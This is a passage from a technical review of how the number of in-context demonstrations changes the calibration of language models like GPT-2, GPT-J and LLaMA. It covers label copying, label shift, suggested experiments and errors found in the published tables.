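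| tweet_eval_hate | 44.4 / 40.0 | 44.7 / 42.6 | 41.7 / 48.7 |
| hate_speech18 | 39.6 / 26.5 | 52.0 / 19.5 | 43.6 / 28.1 |
| tweet_eval_sentiment | 38.0 / 22.5 | 32.1 / 24.7 | 29.5 / 22.3 |
| SemEval restaurants | 43.2 / 18.6 | 42.5 / 18.0 | 40.0 / 17.9 |
| MRPC | 62.9 / 24.1 | 62.8 / 23.6 | 63.1 / 23.0 |
| tweet_eval_emotion | 27.6 / 32.3 | 28.5 / 31.5 | 27.4 / 32.8 |
| SST-2 | 59.8 / 2.8 | 59.0 / 4.1 | 59.5 / 1.9 |

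GPT-2's calibration improved substantially on the first four datasets. On RTE, accuracy stayed at about 50%, so the 12-point fall in ECE must come almost entirely from changes in the model's confidences. The same is true of SemEval laptops. On financial_phrasebank and poem_sentiment, a rise in accuracy matches about half of the fall in ECE.

On Ethos and tweet_eval_hate, more demonstrations made calibration worse. GPT-2 was overconfident overall at every k, because its accuracy was below 50% and confidence rescaled over two labels is always at least 50%. The maximum mean confidence rose from 84% at k = 1 to 91% on Ethos and 90% on tweet_eval_hate at k = 4.

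GPT-2 was also relying more on one label. Between k = 1 and k = 4, its macro-F1 fell from 43.8% to 35.6% on Ethos and from 38.8% to 34.4% on tweet_eval_hate. Its accuracy was below 50%, so the label it favoured was probably the less common one. GPT-J's ECE fell on both tasks over the same range of k, so the same demonstrations and template can move the two models' ECE in opposite directions.

ECE can stay nearly constant while accuracy and confidence both change. On tweet_eval_sentiment, GPT-2's ECE was 22.5% at k = 1 and 22.3% at k = 4, but accuracy fell by 8.5 points. If no bin was underconfident, mean confidence fell by almost the same amount. On MRPC, by contrast, little changed. GPT-2's accuracy stayed at about 63% and its macro-F1 just under 40%, close to the scores of a classifier that always gives the most common label.

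On hate_speech18, ECE fell with the second demonstration and then rose above its starting point, while accuracy rose and then fell. A study would therefore have found either an improvement or a decline, depending on whether it compared only k = 1 with k = 2 or only k = 2 with k = 4.

### The larger model was not better calibrated

GPT-J was 7 to 9 points more accurate than GPT-2 on average at k = 1, 2 and 4, but its mean ECE was 2 to 4 points higher. At k = 4, GPT-2 had the lower ECE on eight of the twelve datasets. GPT-2's maximum mean confidence averaged 68%, compared with 78% for GPT-J. The gap in confidence between the models therefore seems to be larger than the gap in accuracy.

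Neither model could do most of these tasks with this template. A classifier that always gave the most common label would have a mean accuracy of about 58% over the twelve datasets, higher than the best means of GPT-J (53.6%) and GPT-2 (45.4%). GPT-J beat this classifier by more than ten points only on SST-2. GPT-2 beat it only on SST-2 and, by less than one point, on RTE.

The results provide limited evidence about demonstrations in general, because on most datasets the curves show how confidence changes when a model is close to guessing or gives one label too often. Only GPT-J on SST-2 clearly learned the task well, so there is little evidence about how calibration changes as a model learns a task well.

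### How reliable the figures are

Some cells in the published tables appear to be copying errors. GPT-J's test results on MRPC are identical at k = 2 and k = 4, including accuracy, macro-F1, ECE and their standard deviations. The k = 4 values are probably the wrong ones, because they give an accuracy of 51.0%, whereas accuracy on the validation set at k = 4 was 43.2%.

Zhao, Sakai and Inoue's shorter conference paper, from March 2024, supports this. It reports results at k = 4 on seven of the datasets, using every labelled item instead of a test set of 512 and repeating each experiment 20 times. GPT-J's accuracy on MRPC was 43.1% in that paper, and its ECE was 29.1%. Using these values would lower GPT-J's mean accuracy at k = 4 by 0.7 points and raise its mean ECE by 0.1 points, so the error has little effect on the averages.

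A similar duplication affects tweet_eval_sentiment at k = 0, where GPT-J's accuracy, macro-F1 and ECE are the same on the validation and test sets to two decimal places. One set was probably copied from the other, so the first point of that curve is uncertain, but the fall from k = 1 to k = 16 doesn't depend on it.

The conference paper also allows a broader check, with fourteen combinations of model and dataset at k = 4. In ten of them, the two papers' ECEs differ by less than 3.5 points. The agreement is especially close for GPT-2 on Ethos (45.6% and 45.2%) and on RTE (31.8% and 31.4%). The four larger differences are:

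| | ECE on the test set | ECE on the whole dataset |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, poem_sentiment | 30.3 | 15.2 |
| GPT-2, hate_speech18 | 28.1 | 37.5 |
| GPT-J, Ethos | 19.0 | 12.2 |
| GPT-J, hate_speech18 | 9.4 | 14.9 |

For hate_speech18, the choice of test items may be part of the reason. GPT-J's accuracy was 81.3% on the test set and 72.5% on the whole dataset, a difference of more than four standard errors for a random sample of 512. The test set may contain an unusually large share of easy posts or posts with the most common label.

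The choice of items can't explain the difference on poem_sentiment. At k = 4, GPT-J's accuracy was 62.2% in the conference paper, but 37.5% on the validation set and 33.1% on the test set in the longer paper. Those two sets contain 1,024 of the 1,101 poems. Even if GPT-J had labelled all 77 others correctly, its accuracy on the whole dataset would be only about 40%. Something else must have differed, such as the label words or the code, although both papers print the same template.

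This matters because poem_sentiment has the largest rise in GPT-J's ECE after k = 2. The rise may be real in the longer paper's set-up, but it would need to be repeated with known label words before it could count as a general property of GPT-J. The fall on tweet_eval_hate is smooth over five values of k, but it has no such check either, because the conference paper doesn't include that dataset.

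*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a Stanford benchmark known as HELM, provides independent results for GPT-J. Calibration is one of its general metrics, and its tasks include sentiment analysis and toxicity detection. Its standard prompts contain five demonstrations, so its GPT-J scores are most comparable with the k = 4 results here. Because those scores cover only one value of k, they can't confirm the shape of any of the curves.

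## Why the number of demonstrations changes confidence

With one demonstration, GPT-J was right about half the time on several two-label tasks, but its confidence was close to 100%. The most likely reason is that it repeated the label in the demonstration, although the published results don't include a direct test of this. Copying also helps explain why confidence fell on these tasks as the number of demonstrations rose, but it doesn't explain the results on every dataset.

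### Why a base model might be calibrated at all

Training on log loss favors calibration (see the background section). If a model is right on only 60% of the two-label queries it answers with a confidence of 0.7, lowering that confidence to 0.6 would reduce its average log loss on those queries from 0.696 to 0.673. This adjustment requires no information beyond the model's own confidence.

Nakkiran and colleagues prove a general version of this. They consider adjustments that raise or lower the probability of the top answer by an amount that depends only on the model's confidence. A model is perfectly calibrated on a set of questions exactly when no such adjustment would reduce its log loss on them.

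The proof doesn't show that real models reach this point. To conclude that they do, Nakkiran and colleagues assume that training removes any error the model can easily correct, and that the model can estimate how likely it is to give each answer before it starts to answer. The second assumption holds when every label is a single token, because the next-token distribution already contains those probabilities.

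The more doubtful condition is that the model's loss must be close to its minimum on the test questions themselves, not only on the training text as a whole. Nakkiran and colleagues consider this plausible if the questions resemble a reasonably large part of the training text. They expect the condition to fail on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.

An error that appears only on unusual prompts, such as those made of "Input" and "Label" lines, would add almost nothing to the training loss. The size of GPT-J's error also suggests that it is limited to such prompts. At a confidence of 0.98 and an accuracy of 50%, log loss is 1.97, and lowering the confidence to 0.5 would reduce it to 0.69. This reduction is more than fifty times the one in the first example, so training would very likely have corrected the error if it occurred in a common kind of text.

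Patterns that a model learns from web text can also fail to hold in an experiment. *Generative Calibration for In-context Learning* (2023) points out that training text contains runs of positive reviews. After one positive review on a web page, the next may well be positive too, but predicting another positive is no better than chance when an experimenter draws balanced examples at random. A model that is calibrated on web pages could therefore be overconfident in the experiment.

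An artificial prompt doesn't ruin calibration on its own. Nakkiran and colleagues put five examples in every prompt, and nearly all their base models were well calibrated when they answered without reasoning first, including models with under a billion parameters. These models were newer than GPT-2 and GPT-J, and the questions had open-ended answers. Repeating an earlier answer is almost always wrong on such questions, but it is right half the time on a balanced two-label task. Since every prompt had five examples, these results don't show how calibration changes with the number of examples.

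### Three biases in GPT-3

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues identified three biases that affect which answer GPT-3 gives:

- **Majority label.** GPT-3 favours answers that are frequent in the prompt. On a fact-completion task with four demonstrations, 50.2% of its predictions repeated one of the four answers, although a repeat was correct only 24.7% of the time.
- **Latest label.** It also favours answers near the end of the prompt. After three positive film reviews and then one negative, the 2.7-billion-parameter version answered "Negative" nearly 90% of the time.
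- **Common words.** It favours words that are common in its training text. On DBPedia, where all 14 categories are equally common, it predicted "book" eleven times as often as "artist". The correlation between how common a category's name was and how often GPT-3 predicted it was 0.67.

They measured these biases only in GPT-3. Their correction also raised the accuracy of the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2, which suggests that it had similar ones.

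The biases should respond differently to k. If two labels are equally common and the experimenter draws demonstrations at random, the more frequent label in the prompt accounts for 100% of demonstrations at k = 1, and on average for 75% at k = 2, 69% at k = 4, 64% at k = 8 and 60% at k = 16. The majority-label bias should therefore weaken as k grows, but the latest-label bias may not weaken, because some label always comes last. The common-word bias is present even at k = 0, and demonstrations may not outweigh it.

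Zhao, Wallace and colleagues often saw accuracy drop when they added the first demonstration. On DBPedia, for example, mean accuracy fell from 36.0% to 25.9%. They found that the model frequently repeated the class of the single example.

### Did GPT-J copy the label at k = 1?

A model that always repeats the demonstration's label is right whenever the query has the same label, so its accuracy is the sum of the squared class shares. On Ethos, where 56.6% of cases have one label and 43.4% the other, this is 0.566² + 0.434² = 0.509. The table compares this prediction with the accuracy that Zhao, Sakai and Inoue measured for GPT-J.

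| Dataset | Accuracy if GPT-J always copied | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ethos | 50.9% | 50.4% |
| tweet_eval_hate | 51.3% | 50.7% |
| RTE | 50.0% | 50.5% |
| MRPC | 53.6% | 53.5% |
| SST-2 | 50.7% | 73.9% |

The MRPC prediction uses each label's share of the test set, inferred from GPT-2's zero-shot results. GPT-2's accuracy of 63.48% and macro-F1 of 38.83% are exactly what a model would get by giving every query the same label, if that label made up 63.48% of the test set.

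The close match on the first four datasets is weaker evidence than it looks, because random guessing would also give 50% on all of them. Only MRPC can distinguish the proposed explanation from random guessing, and a model that gave the more common label about 63% of the time for some other reason would also match on MRPC.

The hate_speech18 dataset gives a better test because its labels are unbalanced. Copying would give an accuracy of about 76%, guessing randomly among four labels would give 25%, and always choosing the common label would give 87%. GPT-J scored 76.0% on the validation set. It scored 84.9% on the test set, which fits copying only if the common label makes up a larger share of that set, as it seems to.

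GPT-J's results on the same two sets show that it was overconfident on this task at k = 1. Its ECE was 22.7% on the validation set and 14.0% on the test set. Its mean confidence would be about 99% on both sets if it was overconfident in every bin, but 53% on the validation set and 71% on the test set if it was underconfident in every bin. A gap that large is implausible for two random samples of the same dataset.

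On the first four datasets in the table, GPT-J's macro-F1 was between 48.5% and 50.2%. A model that copies would score 50%, and one that always gives the same label would score between 33% and 40%. GPT-J therefore used both labels and did little or no better than chance, yet it was nearly certain each time. Copying would explain this combination, but a fixed preference for one label or simple uncertainty would not. GPT-J might instead have been reacting confidently to some irrelevant feature of the queries, such as their length.

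Counting how often GPT-J's prediction matches the demonstration's label is a direct test of whether it copies that label. On a balanced task, the match rate should be close to 100% if it copies and about 50% if it doesn't.

Copying labels from the demonstrations doesn't explain GPT-J's results on SST-2, a task it could do. GPT-2's one-shot results on RTE look like copying, but on MRPC it gave nearly every query the more common label.

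### From one demonstration to sixteen

Copying could also explain why GPT-J's confidence fell on tasks it never learned. The table compares the upper limit on GPT-J's mean confidence (accuracy plus ECE) with how one-sided an average prompt is.

| | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 8 | k = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of the prompt's more frequent label | 100% | 75% | 69% | 64% | 60% |
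| GPT-J's maximum mean confidence, tweet_eval_hate | 98% | 88% | 78% | 71% | 69% |
| Ethos | 98% | 88% | 77% | – | – |
| RTE | 100% | 90% | 79% | – | 76% |

The three tasks have almost the same limit at each k up to 4, although two are about hate speech and the third is about whether one text follows from another. This suggests that confidence depended mostly on the labels in the prompt and very little on the query. If so, ECE fell because the prompts became more balanced, without GPT-J learning anything about the task.

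This explanation is easy to test at k = 2 because, on a balanced task with two labels, about half the prompts show the same label twice and the other half show one of each. If copying causes the confidence, GPT-J's confidence should be close to 1 when the two labels match and much lower when they differ.

A tendency to give the prompt's most frequent label doesn't explain the results on other datasets. On hate_speech18, this tendency would make a model more accurate with more demonstrations, because the prompt's most frequent label would nearly always be the dataset's most common one. GPT-J's accuracy fell instead. On poem_sentiment, about 62% of demonstrations had the most common label, but at k = 16 GPT-J gave almost every poem a label other than that one. A preference for particular label words is a more plausible cause there. GPT-2 also relied more on one label as k rose on Ethos and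 tweet_eval_hate, so for some combinations of model and task, extra demonstrations seem to strengthen a preference for one label.

### Experiments on copying

In *Z-ICL*, Lyu, Min and colleagues (2022) tested copying in GPT-J. They gave the model a customer review to classify and included the same review among the demonstrations, with either the right or the wrong label. GPT-J's prediction matched that label 90.8% of the time when the label was right and 73.9% when it was wrong. With ordinary demonstrations, GPT-J classified about 84% of these reviews correctly, so without copying it would have matched a wrong label only about 16% of the time.

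This kind of copying depends on how similar the demonstrations are to the query. When Lyu and colleagues chose 16 demonstrations at random, replacing their labels with random ones lowered GPT-J's average accuracy over nine datasets by less than a point. When they chose the demonstrations most similar to the query, random labels lowered accuracy much more. Adding random demonstrations makes a close match more likely, so this effect could grow with k. However, these experiments scored the probability of the review given each label, whereas the usual method scores each label given the review, so they show that GPT-J copies but not how confident it would be in the usual set-up.

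Ali, Wolf and Titov (2024), in *Mitigating Copy Bias in In-Context Learning Through Neuron Pruning*, count a wrong answer as a copying error if it is also the answer to one of the demonstrations. On three simple word tasks, such as turning singular nouns into plurals, most errors by BLOOM-560M, OPT-1.3B and the small GPT-2 were copying errors.

To find the neurons responsible for copying, researchers gave models words paired with their vowel counts and examined cases where the model copied a wrong count. They scaled each neuron's activation from zero to its actual value in 20 steps and measured how much probability this shifted from the correct answer to the copied ones. Removing the neurons that shifted the most probability improved results on many other tasks, which suggests that copying relies partly on the same neurons across tasks.

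That definition of a copying error works less well for classification because, in a task with two labels, every wrong answer counts as a copy once the prompt contains both. A classification study should instead measure how predictions change when the labels in the prompt change.

Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, tested six base models of 0.8 to 8 billion parameters, mainly on labeling short descriptions as "dog" or "cat". All eight demonstrations had the same label, and the queries came from the other class. The models' accuracy was at most 12%, compared with 51% to 86% when the demonstrations had balanced labels. Pythia-1B, which was trained on the same text collection as GPT-J, scored 0%, compared with 56% with balanced labels.

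In a version with four animals, the models put between 83% and 98% of the probability on the repeated label and less than 5% on the correct one, so their raw confidence was at least 0.83 on queries they always got wrong. Doubling the number of demonstrations to sixteen didn't help Pythia-1B, which still scored 0% when they all had the same label. One demonstration with the other label reversed the result when it came last but had no effect when it came first.

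Liu then looked for the cause in Pythia-1B's attention layers, which carry information from earlier parts of the prompt to later ones. Liu ran the model on the same query with correctly labelled demonstrations, saved the outputs of three of its 16 attention layers, and inserted them into the run where every label was "cat". The probability of "dog" rose from 0.048 to 0.431, compared with 0.443 in the control run, and Liu reports an average recovery of 98.4%. The average over all possible choices of three layers was only 18%, so the effect depends heavily on which layers are chosen.

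A similar test on Llama-3.2-1B suggests that copying overrides the right answer late in the computation. Liu applied the model's final output step to its intermediate layers. In layers 9 to 11, the correct label was ahead on almost every query, even when all the demonstrations had the wrong label, but by layer 14 it was ahead on none. If GPT-J works the same way, its confidence at k = 1 could reflect the label in the prompt even though the model had computed something useful about the query.

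Liu's numbers don't apply directly to GPT-J. Eight identical labels bias a model more than one does, and Liu's main experiments don't include k = 1. Liu also counted only queries from the class opposite the repeated label. With an equal mix of both classes, a model that always gave the repeated label would score 50%, close to GPT-J's one-shot accuracy.

Long runs of a single label are rare on balanced tasks but common on imbalanced ones. On hate_speech18, about a third of random prompts with eight demonstrations contain only the more common label.

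### The latest label can also push the other way

Models don't always favor the label of a recent demonstration. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* inserted new demonstrations into a fixed set and measured how Qwen2.5 models' overall preference for the positive label changed. On average, predictions shifted away from the label just added, the opposite of what Zhao, Wallace and colleagues found in GPT-3. On the paraphrase task MRPC, the effect faded as the number of demonstrations grew from 3 to 20.

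The size of the shift also depended on how unexpected the label was. The paper defines surprise as −log p(label), using the probability the model gave to the label just before it appeared in the prompt. On four two-label datasets, a more surprising positive label moved the preference further towards positive, and a more surprising negative one moved it further towards negative. Later demonstrations might therefore matter less because the model already predicts their labels well, and confidence would then level off as k grows. That may apply to GPT-J on SST-2, but probably not on tasks where its predictions stayed at chance.

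Neither direction can be taken for granted in GPT-2 or GPT-J, so the effect of the last label has to be measured in each.

### Label shift

*Generative Calibration for In-context Learning* offers a more general explanation. By Bayes' rule,

p(y|x) ∝ p(x|y) × p(y),

where x is the query and y a label. The first factor is how likely the query's text would be under each label, and the second is how common the model takes each label to be in this context. Label shift means that the first factor is right and the second is wrong.

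This can produce confident errors. Suppose positive and negative reviews are equally common, and that half of all reviews contain evidence that makes "Positive" four times as likely as "Negative", while the other half contain equally strong evidence for "Negative". A model with the right p(y) would have a confidence of 0.8 on every review and be right 80% of the time. The table shows what happens if p(Positive) is too high.

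| Model's p(Positive) | Confidence, positive evidence | Confidence, negative evidence | Accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.86 (predicts "Positive") | 50% | 92% | 42% |
| 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.57 | 80% | 75% | 18% |
| 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 80% | 79% | 6% |
| 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 80% | 80% | 0% |

In the first row, the 24 to 1 odds in favour of "Positive" outweigh the 4 to 1 evidence against it. The model calls every review positive and is very confident, much like GPT-J at k = 1. If half the prompts contained a positive demonstration and half a negative one, the model would use both labels equally often overall and still be right half the time.

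The paper tested this account on film reviews with three models, including GPT-J, and presents the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 as its main example. With four demonstrations, GPT-2 nearly always gave a random positive review a higher probability of "Positive" than a random negative one, with an AUROC typically above 0.95. This AUROC compares positive and negative reviews, whereas the one in earlier sections compares right and wrong answers. But the model's F1 score hardly reached 0.8 because it predicted "Positive" too often.

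To estimate p(y), the authors had the model write 100 new reviews after each prompt and averaged its label probabilities over them. "Positive" got more than half the probability for every arrangement of demonstrations except four negative ones. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues saw a similar pattern in GPT-3. For one prompt, raising the probability threshold for answering "Positive" from 0.5 to 0.68 gave an accuracy of 94%.

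A high AUROC shows that a model ranks examples well, but not that its p(x|y) is right. If a model squared all its odds, odds of 4 to 1 would become 16 to 1, and confidence would rise from 0.80 to 0.94 with no change in ranking or accuracy. Correcting p(y) would not fix this overconfidence. Label shift is a good explanation when a model gives one label too often, but it can't explain confidence that is too high on both labels after the same prompt.

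More demonstrations can make p(y) better or worse. *Generative Calibration for In-context Learning* treats the model as inferring from the prompt what kind of text it is reading. A few positive reviews could come from a mixed collection or from one that contains only positive reviews. A larger random sample makes the mix clearer, which would move the model down the table. But the sample may not match the test set, and the model may give too much weight to the last few demonstrations. If the model is strongly biased toward one label word, extra demonstrations may not correct the bias.

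Copying can be seen as an extreme form of label shift, in which p(y) outweighs anything in the query. A test can distinguish the two by measuring how well the model ranks queries under a fixed prompt. The ranking will be no better than chance if the model ignores the query completely, but it will still be good if the model uses the query and has the wrong p(y).

### Experiments that would separate the explanations

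For their empty-query test, Zhao, Sakai and Inoue used four demonstrations and 512 tries, and scored how evenly the predictions were spread across the labels, from 0 to 1. They left out datasets with a "neutral" label, because "neutral" is a reasonable answer to an empty query. The test detects a fixed preference for one label but can miss copying. A model that always copied the label of one of its random demonstrations on tweet_eval_hate would score 0.98, because its preferences under different prompts cancel out. Detecting copying therefore requires recording the label probabilities for each prompt.

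The table lists what each explanation predicts for four experiments. "Label shift" here means the model still uses the query but has the wrong p(y).

| Experiment | Pure copying | Fixed preference for a label word | Label shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the only label at k = 1 | The prediction changes with it | No change | Changes mainly when the query gives weak evidence |
| Empty query | Favours labels in the prompt, with the same confidence as on real queries | Favours the same label after every prompt | Favours one label, but confidence changes when there is a real query |
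| Vary how many of the k demonstrations have each label, up to all k | Predictions follow the labels, and class AUROC is near 0.5 | Little change | Predictions follow the labels, and class AUROC stays high |
| Reorder the same demonstrations | Predictions change if the model copies by position | Little change | Predictions may change, and class AUROC stays high |

The third experiment should include queries from every class, because Liu's one-sided scoring can't give an overall accuracy or calibration error. The fourth experiment is manageable at k = 4, where two positive and two negative demonstrations can be ordered in 24 ways. Comparing the orders that end in "Positive" with those that end in "Negative" shows whether the model moves towards or away from the latest label.

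Swapping all the labels in a balanced prompt tests whether the model learns from the demonstrations what the labels mean. Each positive review is now labeled "Negative" and each negative one "Positive", but both labels are as frequent as before. The model's predictions should reverse if it learns the new meanings, and stay mostly the same if it relies on what it learned about the words in pretraining. The swap also changes the last label in the prompt, so the experiment needs several demonstration orders to separate the effect of that change.

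These experiments should use the same prompts on every query, because the class AUROC isn't meaningful when each query has different demonstrations. They should also measure accuracy and the signed gap separately for each condition. If confidence stays the same when the query is empty but changes when the labels change, the prompt determines it.

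## Whether larger and newer models show the same pattern

The effect of adding demonstrations differs between models. In Meta's LLaMA models, calibration error often rose with the first demonstration and then fell. In a family of models from the AI company Anthropic, calibration error was lower with five demonstrations than with none. In recent instruction-tuned models, which have had further training to follow instructions, it fell slightly on average but changed erratically on individual tasks. GPT-J's results look most like those of the instruction-tuned models, although GPT-J was not instruction-tuned.

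### LLaMA: error rises and then falls

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) measured ECE, using ten bins, in LLaMA base models with 7 to 30 billion parameters. They tested the models on text classification and reasoning tasks with zero to eight demonstrations, and repeated each experiment ten times. They conclude that the first demonstrations make calibration worse and further ones improve it.

LLaMA-7B on SST-2, the film-review task, is a clear case and a useful comparison for GPT-J, which is similar in size. The table gives ECE in percent, and its GPT-J and GPT-2 figures come from Zhao, Sakai and Inoue.

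| k | LLaMA-7B | GPT-J | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.8 | 3.5 | – |
| 1 | 14.2 | 4.6 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 13.2 | 4.8 | 4.1 |
| 3 | 12.1 | – | – |
| 4 | 10.8 | 10.8 | 1.9 |
| 8 | 6.4 | – | – |
| 16 | – | 10.0 | – |

LLaMA-7B and GPT-J have almost the same ECE as each other at k = 0 and at k = 4, but their errors change differently in between. LLaMA-7B's ECE rises by 10.4 points with the first demonstration and falls at every later step. GPT-J's stays low up to k = 2 and then rises by 6 points. GPT-2's stays close to the finite-sample floor. The experiments probably used different templates and test items, so the shapes of the curves are more comparable than the individual values.

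GPT-J did show the LLaMA pattern on other tasks. On six of its twelve datasets, ECE rose with the first demonstration and was lower at the largest available k than at k = 1, though the zero-shot value for one of the six is doubtful. ECE rose most on two-label tasks where GPT-J was right about half the time but its confidence was close to 100% on every answer.

LLaMA-7B's rise on SST-2 was smaller. In a separate test by Zhang and colleagues, it was right 74% of the time with one demonstration. With that accuracy and an ECE of 14.2%, its mean confidence was at most 88%. A model that only copied the demonstration's label would be right about half the time, so LLaMA-7B must have used the review to some extent. Models can therefore produce curves of the same shape while behaving quite differently.

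At k = 8, LLaMA-7B was right 95.4% of the time, so overconfidence can account for at most 4.6 of the 6.4 points of error that remained. The rest must be underconfidence.

Some LLaMA curves do not rise and then fall, including those for CB, the reasoning tasks and AGNews. On AGNews, the first demonstration lowered LLaMA-30B's error and shrank the gap between its mean confidence and its accuracy from about 16 points to 1.

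### Conflicting figures in the LLaMA study

The first versions of the paper said that calibration gets worse with more demonstrations, while the final version says that it later improves. Both statements fit LLaMA-7B's curve on SST-2, where error is lowest at k = 0, highest at k = 1, and in between at every larger k, including k = 8. Dhar and colleagues instead summarise the paper as showing that calibration error follows no predictable pattern as demonstrations are added, which fits the exceptions.

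Some of the numbers in the final version also disagree, such as the two ECEs mentioned earlier for LLaMA-30B on SST-2 with four demonstrations (0.112 and 0.310). On SST-2 and CB, the two tables differ only at k = 0, 1, 4 and 8, the values an earlier version covered. Three of the CB figures in the second table also match figures in that version. The researchers probably updated the first table but left old results in the second, which would make 0.112 the current value. In another table, LLaMA-30B's results on the question set OpenBook QA are a copy of its results on Commonsense QA.

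The reported one-shot values also conflict for the earlier test with repeated demonstrations, where LLaMA-7B's ECE on SST-2 was 0.111 with eight copies of one demonstration. The table for this test gives a one-shot ECE of 0.098, which suggests that repetition makes calibration slightly worse. But the main results give 0.142 for the same model, task and k, which would mean that repetition improves calibration. It is safer to conclude that eight different demonstrations gave better calibration than eight identical ones.

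The main pattern is visible despite these problems, since the SST-2 curve for LLaMA-7B is smooth over five values of k, but they make it unwise to rely on any single LLaMA figure.

### Anthropic's models: lower error with demonstrations

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) studied Anthropic base models with 0.8, 3, 12 and 52 billion parameters. The main test used all the multiple-choice tasks in BIG Bench, a large collection of tasks for language models. Each prompt labelled the possible answers with letters, and the model answered with a letter. Calibration was typically good with no demonstrations and better with five. It also improved with model size in almost all cases.

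Zhang and colleagues describe this result as monotonic improvement with k, but the multiple-choice comparison includes only k = 0 and k = 5. Error could have risen at k = 1 and fallen again by k = 5. Even that would not fully reconcile the two studies, because LLaMA-7B's error on SST-2 was still higher at k = 8 than at k = 0.

Demonstrations also helped when the models had to judge their own answers. The experimenters had a model answer a question, showed it the answer, and asked whether it was true or false. With no demonstrations, the probability the model gave to "True" was usually close to 50% and poorly calibrated. Adding demonstrations improved calibration more than it improved the model's ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The experiment with text-davinci-003 described earlier had a similar result.

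Across the BIG Bench tasks, Kadavath and colleagues found no noticeable correlation between a model's accuracy and its calibration error. They also found that replacing one answer option with "none of the above" worsened both accuracy and calibration. Even the 52-billion-parameter model chose this option too rarely with five demonstrations in the prompt, and using twenty did not improve performance. Demonstrations therefore don't always remove a bias for or against a label, even in a model more than eight times the size of GPT-J.

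### Instruction-tuned models: small gains on average

*Large Language Models are Miscalibrated In-Context Learners* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) compared prompts with and without demonstrations on seven classification datasets. Its main model was Flan-T5-large, an instruction-tuned model that encodes the prompt with one network and generates the answer with another. Demonstrations clearly lowered ECE on only two datasets, from 0.231 to 0.129 on intent detection and from 0.318 to 0.271 on hate speech. On two others, ECE rose by about 0.04. This comparison can't show how ECE changes as k grows.

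Some of the published ECE values cannot be right. On SST-2 with demonstrations, Flan-T5-large had an accuracy of 95% and an ECE of 0.915. Its log loss was 0.135, so the correct label had an average probability of at least 0.87. Mean confidence was therefore at least 0.87 too, and underconfidence could add at most 0.13 to the ECE. Overconfidence could add at most 0.05, the error rate, so the ECE should be no higher than about 0.17. On SST-2 and RTE, the reported ECE is only a few points below the accuracy, as it would be if every confidence were close to zero. The ECE was probably miscalculated, and the same error may have affected the other datasets.

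Dhar and colleagues (2026) found that, before correction, the accuracy of Phi-4-mini-instruct generally rose with k, but its ECE often did not improve. On When2Call, a task about when a model should use a tool, ECE got worse while accuracy stayed stable. On WikiToxic, a toxicity task, ECE moved up and down at the largest values of k.

The average over tasks varies much less. For Phi-4-mini-instruct, Gemma-4-E4B-it and Qwen3.5-9B, mean uncorrected ECE was 19.0% over k = 3 to 10 and 18.1% over k = 5 to 15. Because the two ranges overlap, the true difference between small and large k is probably bigger than these figures suggest. Dhar and colleagues still call the improvement mild and suggest that more demonstrations mainly raise the model's accuracy without bringing its confidence closer to that accuracy.

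The choice of model affects calibration far more than the number of demonstrations. With random demonstrations, average ECE on the same eight tasks was 25.7% for Phi-4-mini-instruct, 20.9% for Gemma-4-E4B-it and 10.2% for Qwen3.5-9B. Moving from the lower to the higher range of k changed the average by less than one point. These averages start at k = 3, so they can't show whether error peaks with one demonstration, as it did for LLaMA-7B on SST-2.

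### Two 2026 studies of accuracy

Two other 2026 studies vary k over a similar range but don't compare confidence with accuracy. They are still useful because a model whose accuracy changes with k stays calibrated only if its confidence changes by the same amount.

Dwivedi and Soni (2026), in *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, tested five instruction-tuned models on 200 AGNews articles. The table gives macro-F1 in percent.

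| Model | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash Lite | 88.6 | 89.6 | 92.2 | 91.7 | 89.8 | 91.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.5 | 82.5 | 87.5 | 87.1 | 89.1 | 89.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.5 | 86.5 | 86.6 | 84.2 | 83.5 | 55.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 87.7 | 69.5 | 82.0 | 70.4 | 74.6 | 69.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.7 | 75.7 | 63.5 | 71.5 | 78.5 | 78.1 |

Llama 3.3 70B had the best zero-shot F1 score but lost 27 points by k = 2. For the model to stay calibrated, its mean confidence would have had to fall by about as much. The results don't show whether it did, because F1 doesn't measure confidence and the experimenters recorded only the text of each answer. When they call a model "well-calibrated" with no demonstrations, they mean that it already does the task well.

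The exact shapes of these curves may not generalize. Each value of k used a fixed set of demonstrations, ordered by class, so an unusual example or an unhelpful last label could shift a whole column of results for one model. The score also depends on reading the model's written answer correctly. An early version of the parser misread many of Llama 3.3 70B's answers, which greatly lowered the model's scores until Dwivedi and Soni corrected the parser. Reading label probabilities directly, as in the GPT-2 and GPT-J experiments, avoids this problem.

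In *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026) tested five instruction-tuned models with roughly 3 to 9 billion parameters on three kinds of natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They used up to 15 demonstrations and ten random sets of examples. The best number of demonstrations depended on the model. Llama 3.1 8B did best with one on all three tasks, while Gemma 2 did best with 10 or 15.

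The label of a single demonstration often affected a model's predictions. On MNLI, a three-label task, the total variation distance between Llama 3.2 3B's predicted label frequencies and the true ones was 0.607 after one "neutral" example, 0.278 after one "entailment" example, and 0.260 with no demonstrations. This distance is the share of predictions that would have to change for the frequencies to match. A model that gave every query the same label would score 0.667, because the three labels are equally common. Mistral 7B showed no significant sensitivity to the demonstration's label.

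Phi-4 Mini was even more biased toward one label on MNLI. With one demonstration, it gave nearly all queries the same label, and it still did poorly with five. With 10 to 15, it scored about the same as Gemma 2, the best model in the study.

Dikaios and colleagues use "calibration" to mean the match between predicted and true label frequencies. But they chose each prediction by computing rescaled probabilities for every label, so someone with their saved outputs could calculate ECE at every k without rerunning the models.

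### Why the studies disagree

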